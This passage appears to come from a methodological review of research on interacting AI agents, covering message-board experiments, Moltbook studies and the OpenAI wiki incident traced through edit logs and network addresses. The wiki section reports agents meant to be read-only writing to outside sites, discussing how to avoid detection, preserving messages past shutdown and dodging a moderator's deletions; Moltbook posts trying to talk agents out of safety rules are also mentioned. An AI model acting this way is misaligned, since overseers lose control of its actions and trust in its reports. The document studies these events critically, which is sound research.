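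The transcripts that Eichhorn and colleagues inspected suggest an explanation. Argon's agents organised their work early, and some held back their queries until others had reported first results. Agents on other models tended to share what they knew only after using up most of their queries. This difference could also reverse a ranking of the closed models. Argon scored below OpenAI's Sol and Astra models without the board but above both with it.

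Researchers who use a weaker model as a stand-in could miss the communication altogether. Among OpenAI's models, messages per run rose from zero for GPT-6 Luna to about 7 for Terra, 28 for Sol and 35 for Astra. In another test, modelled on the OpenAI incident, the researchers removed the board and left a note in a shared folder, in which a fictitious agent asked others to exchange data. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 found the note and none replied. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run where they had four or eight queries per function.

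The scaffold also mattered, because no agent on any of the five models in this test tried to make contact when the shared folder was empty. In the real incident, however, agents had found a channel without a note to help them. Eichhorn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show how readily agents make contact without such help. The experiment also used only one family of tasks and never mixed different models in a group.

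### Whether stand-ins can represent the strongest models

The case for using open platforms as stand-ins is that researchers can follow a false claim from one agent's memory to another's, close a communication channel and run the task again, or read the models' activations. The AI Village's budget also suggests that groups much smaller than an AI company can afford such work.

The main objection to open stand-ins is that the strongest models are unreleased, so no outside stand-in can match them. In the OpenAI incident, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved, and even the invited investigators could not query the internal OpenAI model behind some of the others. Eichhorn and colleagues tested GPT-6.1, a later version of Sol.

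Researchers cannot correct for this by assuming that stronger models will show more of every group behaviour. In the available results, larger models were less likely to follow a wrong majority, while OpenAI's stronger models were more likely to communicate without being asked. Testing successive models from one company could reveal a trend, but the trend may not continue. For example, Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models posted nothing on the message board, but its Fable model posted about five messages per run.

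The objection is therefore a very strong reason not to declare a closed system safe based on a stand-in. It is a much weaker reason not to use stand-ins to find problems, since a developer can check whether its own system has the same weakness. Developers could also run published tests on their unreleased models and report results such as how many messages the agents exchanged and how much their scores changed, though outsiders would still have to trust the figures.

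## Observing agents on a public social network

The AI Village has a few dozen agents, and one team set them all up. Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, has far more, and they belong to thousands of separate owners. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March. Its design copies the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on posts, reply to comments and vote. In theory, people may only watch.

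### Who posts, and what outsiders can see

To add an agent to Moltbook, its owner points it at an instruction file on the site. The agent, which usually runs on OpenClaw, registers an account, and the owner claims the account with a post on X. From then on the agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, as Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues explain in *Form Without Function* (2026). It reads the feed and may comment on posts or write its own. Agents on Moltbook can therefore act alike because they read each other's posts or because they all follow the same checklist.

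The rule against human posters was easy to break. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent, and the site at first left the keys of about 1.5 million agents in an unsecured database. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled these agents, an average of 88 each. Most accounts were idle. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 agents that posted or commented in the first eight months.

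Establishing who owns the active agents is harder. Zerhoudi and colleagues linked agent profiles to 106,916 X accounts, nearly all of which had claimed exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. That conclusion seems too strong, because one person could have created many of these accounts. The default picture was still in place on 98.8% of them, and the median account had no followers. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that 136 agent names had together posted the same text 2,411 times.

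Researchers can see the text, time, author, community and votes of each post. They generally don't know the agent's model, prompt, memory or tools, as Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues note in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026). They also generally don't know whether a person told the agent what to write, and there is no public record of what an agent read but didn't respond to. Agents seldom supply this information themselves, and only 1.5% name a model in their profile.

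### Collecting data without taking part

Most research on Moltbook relies on passive collection, in which a program copies public activity and never posts, comments or votes. The researchers therefore cannot influence the agents they study. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset built this way. The program fetches the 50 newest posts every two minutes and updates the agents' profiles every 15 minutes. By 14 April it had gathered 2.6 million posts and 1.2 million comments.

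The main weakness is coverage, the share of the relevant activity that a dataset contains. The program makes 720 requests a day, which can collect at most 36,000 posts. That was enough for March and April, when agents typically wrote about 20,000 a day. On 9 February agents wrote 371,085 posts, and Gautam and colleagues estimate that the program collected fewer than 10% of them. Comments are a bigger problem, because only 23.8% of the posts that had received comments have even one comment in the archive.

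Missing comments can make agents look less sociable than they are. Suppose some pairs of agents commented once on each other's posts, and an archive keeps a random half of all comments. For each comment it keeps from such a pair, there is a 50% chance that it lost the other. The measured rate of reciprocity, the share of links between agents that go both ways, would then be half the true rate.

### Posting times as a sign of human control

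In Moltbook's first days, agents seemed to claim consciousness, start a religion and declare hostility to humanity, and their posts drew worldwide attention. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out whether people were behind these posts, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the first two weeks.

The method relies on the agents' schedule. At first, Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

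CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

Intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a CoV of about 0.2, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV above 1. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. The scores used only posts, because agents may comment in reaction to others at any time. Only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts could receive a score, which left out 82% of the total. Li classified 15.3% of the scored agents as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

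This classifier can easily mistake an autonomous agent for a human-directed one, because agents decide at each check whether to post. Suppose an agent checks the site exactly on schedule and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The intervals between its posts then have

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at a quarter of its checks has a CoV of 0.87. Li would classify it as unclear, even though no person is involved. The agent would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks to be classified as autonomous.

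Moltbook also changed the schedule on 5 February, in the middle of the study period, from every four hours to every 30 minutes. An agent that obeyed both versions would look irregular because of its obedience. Zerhoudi and colleagues even read irregular timing as a sign of automation. Among the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their study, 99 were irregular, but most acted in rapid bursts that no person could type. (Their measure includes comments, which partly explains the difference.)

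The opposite error is also possible, where the timing looks autonomous even though the idea came from a person. Someone can schedule prompts at regular times, as Li acknowledges, or write a standing instruction to preach a religion and then leave the agent alone.

Li found no significant association between timing and either promotional language or the type of X account that owned the agent, so neither signal provides independent support for the classifier. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different kinds of human influence. They may, but the same result would also be likely if the timing measure were mostly noise.

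Activity by time of day is another possible clue. Zhang and colleagues found peaks during American and European business hours in the first nine days and inferred that people ran most agents interactively. Gautam and colleagues found a much flatter pattern over 78 days, with each hour of the day accounting for between 3.45% and 5.34% of posts. Even a strong daily rhythm would be weak evidence of interactive use, since an agent running on a laptop stops when its owner closes the lid.

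### The shutdown as a natural experiment

For validation, Li relied mainly on a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some agents much as an experimenter would. Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the exposed database and reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the paper's start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

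Li reasoned that people actively directing their agents would notice the restart first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall (although the main classification puts the overall share at 54.8%). Li takes this as confirmation that humans direct the irregular agents.

The reset affected every agent, so there was no comparison group. A quick return also shows only that an owner was paying attention, and an attentive owner may still let the agent write its own posts.

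More seriously, the outage itself makes agents look irregular. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of zero over 20 intervals. Adding one gap of 68 hours raises its CoV to about 1.9, well into the human-influenced range. In describing the method, Li mentions removing intervals shorter than a second, but not the outage. Agents that came back immediately had often posted before the shutdown, so they were especially likely to have this gap in their record, while agents that joined later did not have it.

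This could also explain a contradiction in the paper. From 3 to 6 February, a period that begins with the restart and so contains no such gap, the autonomous share was 47.9%, up from 9.2% around the time of the shutdown. Li attributes this rise to autonomous agents resuming before human operators did, which is the opposite of the main claim. Recalculating every score without the outage would be a simple check, and Li has published the code. Li also warns that the paper went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks and that errors may remain.

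### Viral posts, a bot farm and reply chains

Li traced six viral themes to the first post or comment that contained matching keywords. The accounts that started consciousness, cryptocurrency and "Crustafarianism", a joke religion about crustaceans, had irregular timing. The account that started anti-human content had a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.88, in the unclear range. Timing could not classify the accounts that started the other two themes, secret languages and affectionate talk of "my human". Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only 15.3% of classified agents were autonomous, so four agents picked at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51).

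Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, which Li interprets as a sign that it depended on human effort. This is doubtful because the "my human" theme also fell almost fourfold, more than consciousness or Crustafarianism, even though it was suggested to every agent in Moltbook's own instruction file. Thousands of new agents joined in the same period, which could have diluted all the early themes.

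The evidence of staging is better for particular posts. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

The evidence of bot farming is much stronger than the timing classification. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those Li collected for the initial period, and nearly all of their dated comments came on 5 February. Their share of comments fell to 0.5% after that day. On 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A shared script is the most plausible explanation. Li attributes all four accounts to one operator, but their comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents, which Li concedes is evidence against a single operator.

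Zhang and colleagues, who studied the same period, report that posts containing attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules, had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts, and conclude that the platform rewards attacks. But three of the four highest-scoring posts came from accounts in Li's bot farm. The top post's score of 730,718 would require nearly 27 votes from every agent in the dataset, and another popular post included working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. The scores were almost certainly fake, and those four posts account for more than half of the attack posts' average.

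Li also claims that human influence fades quickly along reply chains. Among 267 threads with at least one reply to a comment, those begun by human-influenced agents went from an average of 119 words in the post to 65 in direct comments and 16 in replies to those comments. For autonomous agents, the figures were 67, 68 and 38. Li fitted the curve

y(d) = a × e^(−λd) + c

where d is the number of steps from the post and λ is the speed of decay. The half-life, ln 2 / λ, came out at 0.58 steps for human-influenced threads and 0.72 for autonomous ones.

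These half-lives describe only length, which doesn't show whether a reply adopts the post's idea or ignores it. To measure influence, researchers would have to follow the content, for example by checking whether an unusual claim in a post reappears in replies more often than in unrelated threads. The curve also fits the autonomous threads poorly, because their length did not fall in the first step.

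### Social output and social substance

Zhang and colleagues used an early part of the Observatory archive to study 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 28 January to 5 February. They searched the text for words associated with social life and found about 100,000 mentions each of governance and the economy. Agents had also created 50 submolts related to religion. The researchers describe this as an emergent society, but they found little conversation, with 88.8% of comments responding directly to a post and only 4.1% of interacting pairs having commented in both directions. They call the gap between social output and social substance an "illusion of sociality".

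The contrast is real, but a keyword count exaggerates its first half, because an agent can mention voting without setting up a government. Crustafarianism, the best-known religion, had 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

For the second half, later studies help to separate real patterns from gaps in the data:

| Study | Period in 2026 | Comments collected | Reciprocity | Deepest reply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
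| Li | 27 January to 10 February | 447,043 | 1.09% | Not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 345,580 | 4.1% | 4 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 6.7 million | 3.3% | 47 |

The limit of four replies that Zhang and colleagues treat as a structural ceiling does not appear in the larger dataset, whose creators went back to 7,243 busy posts to collect the full threads. Reciprocity is still low and most threads are still shallow, with no replies to any comment in 85.6% of the threads that have comments. Larger discussions are deeper. Among those with at least 25 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% had no replies to comments and that the typical maximum depth was three.

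Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with rates of 22% to 60% on human platforms, but the 22% is for followers on Twitter, a different kind of link. Di Ciocco and colleagues make a fairer comparison by applying the same method to Moltbook and to Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had just let its users create communities. They counted how often each possible pattern of comments among three users occurred. Patterns with a two-way exchange were more common on Reddit, while the pattern in which one user comments on two others who never respond was more common on Moltbook.

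Low reciprocity may reflect the agents' checklist more than their abilities. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare behaviour before and after six changes. When a redesigned checklist appeared around 1 March, daily posts fell by 48%. After limits on new agents took effect on 8 February, the average number of actions an agent took on its first day fell from 33 to 4.

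These are also natural experiments, and they are useful because the researchers could read the instructions. But every agent received the new files at about the same time, so again there was no unaffected group. The agents' behaviour also did not always match the instructions. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, although the new rules allowed only three.

### Collective behaviour, imitation or staging

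*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports that posts with risky instructions drew more norm-enforcing replies than neutral posts did, a pattern it calls "selective social regulation". This is weak evidence that the norm arose in the group, because developers train models to warn people about risky instructions, and an isolated agent might write the same replies. To test for this, researchers would need to show the same posts to agents that had never seen Moltbook. Ideally, these agents would have the same models and prompts as the ones on Moltbook, but researchers don't know what those are.

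De Marzo and colleagues make a more modest claim from a larger dataset of 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October. After excluding posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of all comments, they found that a few posts attracted most of the discussion and that discussions grew more slowly as they aged, roughly as on human platforms. The exception was upvotes, which grow in proportion to the number of comments on Reddit but as that number to the power 0.79 on Moltbook. A Moltbook discussion with ten times as many comments therefore has only about six times as many upvotes.

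These regularities don't depend on any single staged post, and they show that activity on the site has a stable large-scale structure. They are weaker evidence of its causes, because a feed that favours popular posts can concentrate attention whoever is reading it. The researchers tested and ruled out several explanations for the difference in upvotes, including hidden downvotes and the author's reputation. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the checklist told agents to comment but for a time left out upvoting.

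Another view is that agents imitate the forums in their training data. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) quotes Vijoy Pandey of Cisco, who sees agents "pattern-matching their way through trained social media behaviors". This explains well why their posts sound like Reddit, but it is compatible with emergent behaviour, since an agent that learned how to reply from Reddit can still be influenced by what it reads on Moltbook. Agents probably do respond to each other's content to some extent. Using an automated classifier, Zerhoudi and colleagues found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the replies they examined, but found support for the earlier message in 34.2%. However, the classifier was trained on human debates and may misjudge agents.

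Goyal and colleagues show that overlapping membership between communities can be mistaken for group influence. Compared with Reddit communities on the same topics, the five Moltbook communities they studied seemed unusually alike, as if agents had converged on one style. But 33.8% of the agents posted in more than one of the five, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. When the researchers kept only agents that posted in a single community, the Moltbook communities were at least as distinct as Reddit's.

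Shuffling gives a similar check on whether agents form communities of interest. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped communities that shared many users and measured how similar their posts were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.609 on Reddit and 0.426 on Moltbook. Randomly shuffling the content lowered these averages to 0.344 and 0.347. Shared interests therefore explain agents' choice of communities much less than people's.

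Human staging convincingly explains some famous posts and much of the early voting, but it poorly explains the 19.6 million comments, since people could hardly have directed them one by one. The data support a limited form of collective behaviour, in which agents respond to the same feed and produce stable patterns of attention, but do not establish that agents developed shared beliefs or institutions of their own.

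### Access after Meta's purchase

Gautam and colleagues warned that Meta's purchase might affect access to data, but the public interface stayed open. Di Ciocco and colleagues collected data through it until 31 July, and De Marzo and colleagues did so until 6 October. Both groups have published their data.

Collection did become less complete. From June, the crawler run by De Marzo and colleagues caught about 85% of new posts as they appeared, compared with nearly all in the launch weeks. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting et al. (2026) attribute their final dataset of only 3,050 posts to strict request limits and other access constraints. But such limits existed before the purchase, and other teams gathered millions of posts despite them. Neither case therefore shows that Meta restricted research.

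### Scale without control

Many people with different aims deployed the agents on Moltbook, and no researcher designed their interactions. The population was also large enough to reveal patterns that experiments with five towns or six agents could not. No experiment in the earlier sections combines these advantages, which make Moltbook good evidence about how much agents post, how often they answer each other and how activity changes when the platform changes its rules.

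Public posts are much weaker evidence about causes, because researchers don't know the agents' prompts, models or owners, and any of these could be a common cause of the patterns they see. Collecting more posts will not solve this problem. Li suggests controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. Researchers could also ask a sample of owners to share their agents' prompts and logs, and test the timing classifier on agents whose history they know. Even a few hundred such agents would reveal more about human influence than another million anonymous posts.

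## Inferring hidden systems from the traces they leave in public

Researchers who study Moltbook know where to find the agents. Elsewhere on the internet, an agent can change a price or edit a page without identifying itself, so outsiders see only the effect. They have to infer what kind of system probably caused it and then, if they can, which company ran that system. The inference is only as reliable as their grounds for ruling out other causes that could have left the same traces.

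### Petrol prices

Economists faced this problem before language models could act as agents. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, asked how pricing software had affected competition between petrol stations in Germany. The software became widely available there around 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. The prices themselves were available in great detail, because German stations have had to report every price change to a government office since 2013. The economists therefore inferred adoption from pricing behaviour:

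1. For each station, they measured how often it changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted when a rival changed its price. Software would probably affect all three.
2. They searched each measure for a structural break, a date on which the station's usual behaviour changed abruptly and stayed changed.
3. They labelled a station as an adopter if at least two of the three measures broke at about the same time.
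4. They compared the margins of adopters and other stations, a margin being the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost.

Many of the breaks fell around the time the software was spreading, which is some evidence that the labels were right. Adopters' margins rose by about 9% on average, but only where they had local competitors. The clearest results came from local markets with just two stations. Margins there didn't change when one station adopted, but rose by 28% when both did. In the 2024 journal version, the economists report the same pattern for markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

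Better demand prediction alone would not easily explain this pattern, because it would also help a station with no rivals or one whose rival still set prices by hand. The pattern suggests that the effect comes from two programs reacting to each other. Margins also took about a year to start rising, which would be consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut one another.

Wrong labels could undermine the inference, but random errors would mostly make a real effect look smaller. Suppose each adopter label is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent. Both labels would then be right in 64% of apparent two-adopter markets (0.8²). If margins rise only where both stations really adopted, the measured increase would be about two thirds of the true one.

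Non-random errors are more serious. A new owner or a new pricing policy at headquarters could cause a break and also raise margins. Stations that expected to earn more might also have been keener to buy the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions by whole brands to predict which stations would adopt it, because a brand's headquarters is unlikely to choose software because of conditions at one station. This works well for local differences, but it fails if headquarters introduced the software together with other changes that raised margins.

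Even if the labels are right, prices don't show what the programs were doing. The programs may have learned to avoid price wars, or someone may have programmed them to. Two stations may also have bought software from the same supplier, which would be a common cause of their behaviour. The study is good evidence that competition weakened where rivals adopted pricing software, but weaker evidence of how that happened.

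### How researchers found the German wiki

The economists in the petrol study knew that the software existed and roughly when it had spread. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen had less information when they began searching the internet for unauthorised agents after the attack on Hugging Face. They published their findings on 4 September 2026 as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, through a group called the Nightingale Collective.

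*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the researchers' account of their search, which began by identifying likely places to find agents. They asked the language model Kimi K3 what kinds of website a supposedly read-only agent might still be able to write to. Its answers included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for examples, the second wiki program it listed was UseModWiki, which is more than 20 years old. Related software ran DSEWiki, a German-language site for programmers.

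The method relies on the fact that language models learn from much of the same text, so one model's guess about where to leave a message is a fair guide to where another would try. But it can miss any site that Kimi would not think of.

DSEWiki also had an unusually clear baseline. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), it had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers found roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits there.

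*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, lists the researchers' reasons for thinking that software agents were a better explanation for the posts than people. The posters worked at superhuman speed, called themselves and each other agents, and concentrated on the kind of technical question that AI companies use to train and test models. An ordinary spam program can also post quickly, but these posters adapted. When a volunteer moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, they noticed the order and created backup pages whose names began with ZZZ.

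### What the edit log held

The researchers used the wiki's edit history, which keeps earlier versions of pages, to rebuild pages that the moderator had deleted. They also published their data, which covers DSEWiki and several smaller wikis on the same host. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, counts 14,591 saved versions of 4,579 pages in the release, 19,913 logged events, such as saves and deletions, and 3,103 author names. The release is smaller than the full find, which the researchers put at about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, so percentages based on the release may not hold for the whole.

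The server records the time of each edit, which makes dating the activity fairly easy. An author can write any date in a post but cannot so easily change the server's. Willison gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Activity |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki, UseModWiki's practice page |
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | The moderator notices and starts to clean up |
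| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents start making the ZZZ backup pages |
| 22 June | Activity falls to zero |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits on a different topic |

About three quarters of the edits came in one week of an episode often described as lasting six. Some agents wrote the time in their messages, which readers can compare with the log. One warned on 19 June that a deletion sweep was under way "as of external 14:04 UTC".

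The messages explain much of the activity. The agents had to answer research questions in timed rounds, and they left answers for others working on the same questions. They also discussed how to avoid detection and how to preserve their messages after they were shut down. Researchers can read what one agent wrote about another, which is much more direct evidence of interaction than the economists had.

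### Measuring coordination in the log

Reading messages shows that some agents cooperated, but not how common this was. Murtuza tried to measure how common it was by counting the pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same wiki page within 24 hours. To get a baseline, Murtuza shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times and repeated the count each time. A real count unusually high compared with the shuffled counts would mean that agents edited pages soon after one another more often than chance predicts.

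The first attempt seemed to find this, with a p-value of 0.0005, but only because the program had already discarded every pair in which both edits came from the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were therefore by different agents, and no shuffle could match a score of 100%. The p-value was the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can give, 1/2,001. Murtuza noticed the error because the number of pairs by different agents equalled the total number of pairs.

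The corrected test gave the opposite result. It excluded agents with fewer than five edits, as well as eight general pages, including the front page, which nearly every visitor edits. In 24,052 of the remaining 27,162 pairs (88.6%), the two edits came from different agents, significantly fewer than in the shuffled data. Agents tended to edit the same page several times in a row.

This result is not evidence against the cooperation seen in the messages. The test only counts edits, so it would miss cooperation in which one agent posts an answer and a hundred others read it. It also treats each name as one agent, so an agent that changed its name between edits would look like two agents cooperating, and several copies using the same name would look like one agent working alone.

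To find messages directly, Murtuza first searched for ordinary words such as "message", "send" and "reply", which matched only 33 edits. After reading samples, Murtuza added words that the agents actually used, such as "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed", and the number of matches rose to 4,320, or 31.6% of the edits analysed. Murtuza then read 132 of the matches and found that each contained at least one of the more distinctive terms. This is reassuring about the search, but a match doesn't show that anyone received the post.

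The log contains clearer evidence that agents responded to the moderator, since it links 62 edits, made under 53 names, to the deletions they reversed. Murtuza also found that pages received an average of 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, and suggests that deletion suppressed activity. That conclusion seems too strong, because the moderator was deleting pages that agents had recently edited, so edits would probably have fallen anyway, and all activity on the wiki stopped on 22 June. The small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the drop, but it doesn't rule out either of these.

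### Who ran the agents

Attribution means working out which model, company or person stands behind an observed action. A clue points to OpenAI only if it would be less likely under some other operator:

odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue if OpenAI) / P(clue if someone else)

The agents' names were the most visible clue. About half of them, well over a thousand, suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". But anyone can type a name, and models from other companies have sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, probably because they learned from text that ChatGPT wrote. Agents could also have copied the style from earlier posts. The names therefore provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence than their count.

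Network addresses are harder to fake than names. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that 98.5% of the suspected agent edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. But Azure has many other customers. If one in five other possible operators would have used it (an invented figure), the addresses would multiply the odds that OpenAI was the operator by five at most, however many edits there were, because an operator chooses its cloud service only once. The addresses are better evidence that the agents had a single operator, because unconnected people would probably have used several services.

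The researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches web pages for ChatGPT. This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who asks ChatGPT about a page can trigger such a visit.

The sudden stop, like the shared cloud service, suggests that the agents had a single operator. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* notes that agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the 30 days before activity stopped on 22 June. Hundreds of independent users are unlikely to have all quit on the same day, so someone probably switched the agents off. Willison presumes that it was OpenAI, but the operator could have been another company, and the agents' task may have ended on schedule. The moderator is less likely to have blocked them, because edits resumed briefly in July.

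The strongest public clue to who ran the agents was a series of visits from OpenAI. The researchers observed repeated visits to the wiki by the company's employees after the episode, and noze's timeline lists 33 addresses attributable to OpenAI on 26 June, four days after the agents stopped and ten weeks before the report came out. A company's staff would have little reason to take an interest in an almost dead German wiki unless they knew that something had happened there. Someone might have complained to OpenAI because its name was all over the posts, in which case staff would have visited even if the agents belonged to another company. The visits are still evidence against a prank, because a prankster could easily rent Azure servers and invent names but could not send visitors from OpenAI's own network.

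Together, these clues made OpenAI by far the most likely operator. Two people familiar with the matter also told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier.

### OpenAI's response

In OpenAI's first response, on 4 September, a spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not had a chance to review, and that Reuters and the researchers had refused its request for access. The spokesperson also denied that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. After analysing some of the material, the company disputed one outside expert's view that the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to hacking.

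OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE, it also admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company's statement that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand". Misalignment is the industry's word for unintended behaviour by AI. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on its models' behaviour.

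The researchers' attribution was therefore right, which is encouraging for methods of this kind. But it is only one success, and the agents had made attribution unusually easy by naming their developer. Outsiders also cannot expect every company to confirm a correct attribution within a day.

### The search for more sites

Within hours of the data's publication, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had found further sites. Axios reports that he gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names the wiki's agents had used and the phrases they had repeated. He belongs to the Swarmchasers, the volunteer group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

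Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups for a second Reuters report, published on 9 September. Many looked for exact strings of data from the German wiki that appeared elsewhere at about the same time. Others matched usernames, or looked for edits about the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Some traced the activity to Azure addresses.

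Such matches vary greatly in strength. A long, arbitrary string that appears on two sites in the same week is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A similar username is weaker evidence of a shared operator, because copies of one model may invent similar names without any contact. A shared question about cancer rates suggests a shared task, but students and journalists also look up those rates. Investigators could estimate the rate of false matches by searching for the same names and phrases in wiki pages from before the agents existed.

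Another problem is that once the agents' phrases were published, anyone could copy them onto a website as a joke. Dates can help rule this out. Readers of *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on the forum LessWrong listed short links created on 18 June through a service run by Vanderbilt University. That was during the wiki's busiest week and long before the phrases became public, so a later prankster could not have created the links unless the recorded dates are wrong.

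Von Arx's group counted 23 further sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff counted at least 10. Most of the investigators' lists shared a core of wikis, sites for storing text and two universities' link shorteners. This agreement is useful, but the lists were not fully independent, because the investigators worked from the same data and three of the six sets of findings were on social media, where the others could see them.

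Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, which left little text to search for a distinctive string. Reuters could not verify each claim, and Axios reported on 10 September that much of the activity had no independent confirmation. By then OpenAI had publicly acknowledged only the German wiki, though the University of Toronto, which runs the other link shortener, said the company had contacted it about "possible activity on our site".

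A search based on known names and phrases also favours agents that resemble those already found. Agents that wrote in another language or used ordinary names would be much harder to find, as would any whose posts a site had permanently erased. Von Arx said of the remaining activity, "We have no idea how much is out there."

### What the posts leave out

The posts are good evidence of what agents wrote, when they wrote it and how some of them reacted to deletions, but weak evidence of why they acted as they did. According to Murtuza, the researchers describe one agent that deliberately sacrificed its own performance to pass information to another that had fallen behind. The agent may have made that choice, or it may have misjudged the time it had left. Its private reasoning could help distinguish these explanations, but outsiders can see only the message.

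Outsiders also cannot read the agents' instructions. Von Arx told Reuters that it seemed "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this", which is reasonable, since the agents were apparently only supposed to read the web. But the behaviour would be more worrying if the prompt forbade contact with other agents than if it never mentioned it, and the posts would look the same in both cases. The researchers also could not tell whether the task was part of a model's training or a test of a finished model.

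That uncertainty affects the most interesting question about the group, which is how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents to go there because earlier ones had scored better after finding answers on it. One LessWrong reader proposes instead that the agents searched for suitable sites separately and tried this one early because they shared the same background knowledge, in which case they began interacting only after they arrived. The public log fits both explanations, but OpenAI could test them by checking whether later agents went straight to the wiki or still had to search for it.

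## Experiments and incident reports by AI companies

OpenAI has its agents' instructions, their private reasoning and the model itself, so it can investigate how the agents came to share one obscure wiki. Staff at AI companies can also experiment on models that the public cannot use. They don't pay retail prices for each request, so they can repeat a long experiment many times. In one Anthropic test, three agents worked for up to four hours per run, and the company did 120 runs with each model. That is up to 1,440 hours of agent work per model, whereas Emergence World has one published run per town.

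The test is one of several experiments in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*.

### A joint search for software flaws

In another of these experiments, 45 agents received the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this setup with its standard method, in which agents work alone on assigned parts of the code.

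With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the connected agents found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models write), or 9.9 flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or 3.2 per million. However, the independent agents had to focus on the core code, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside it. Counting only flaws in the core code, the connected agents found about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. The rest of the connected agents' advantage may come from being free to choose where to search, which Anthropic could have allowed the independent agents to do too.

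Only 12 flaws were found by both the group and the independent agents. The group found another 254, and the independent agents another nine. Anthropic also describes the methods as largely complementary because of this small overlap, but the independent agents added little to what the group found.

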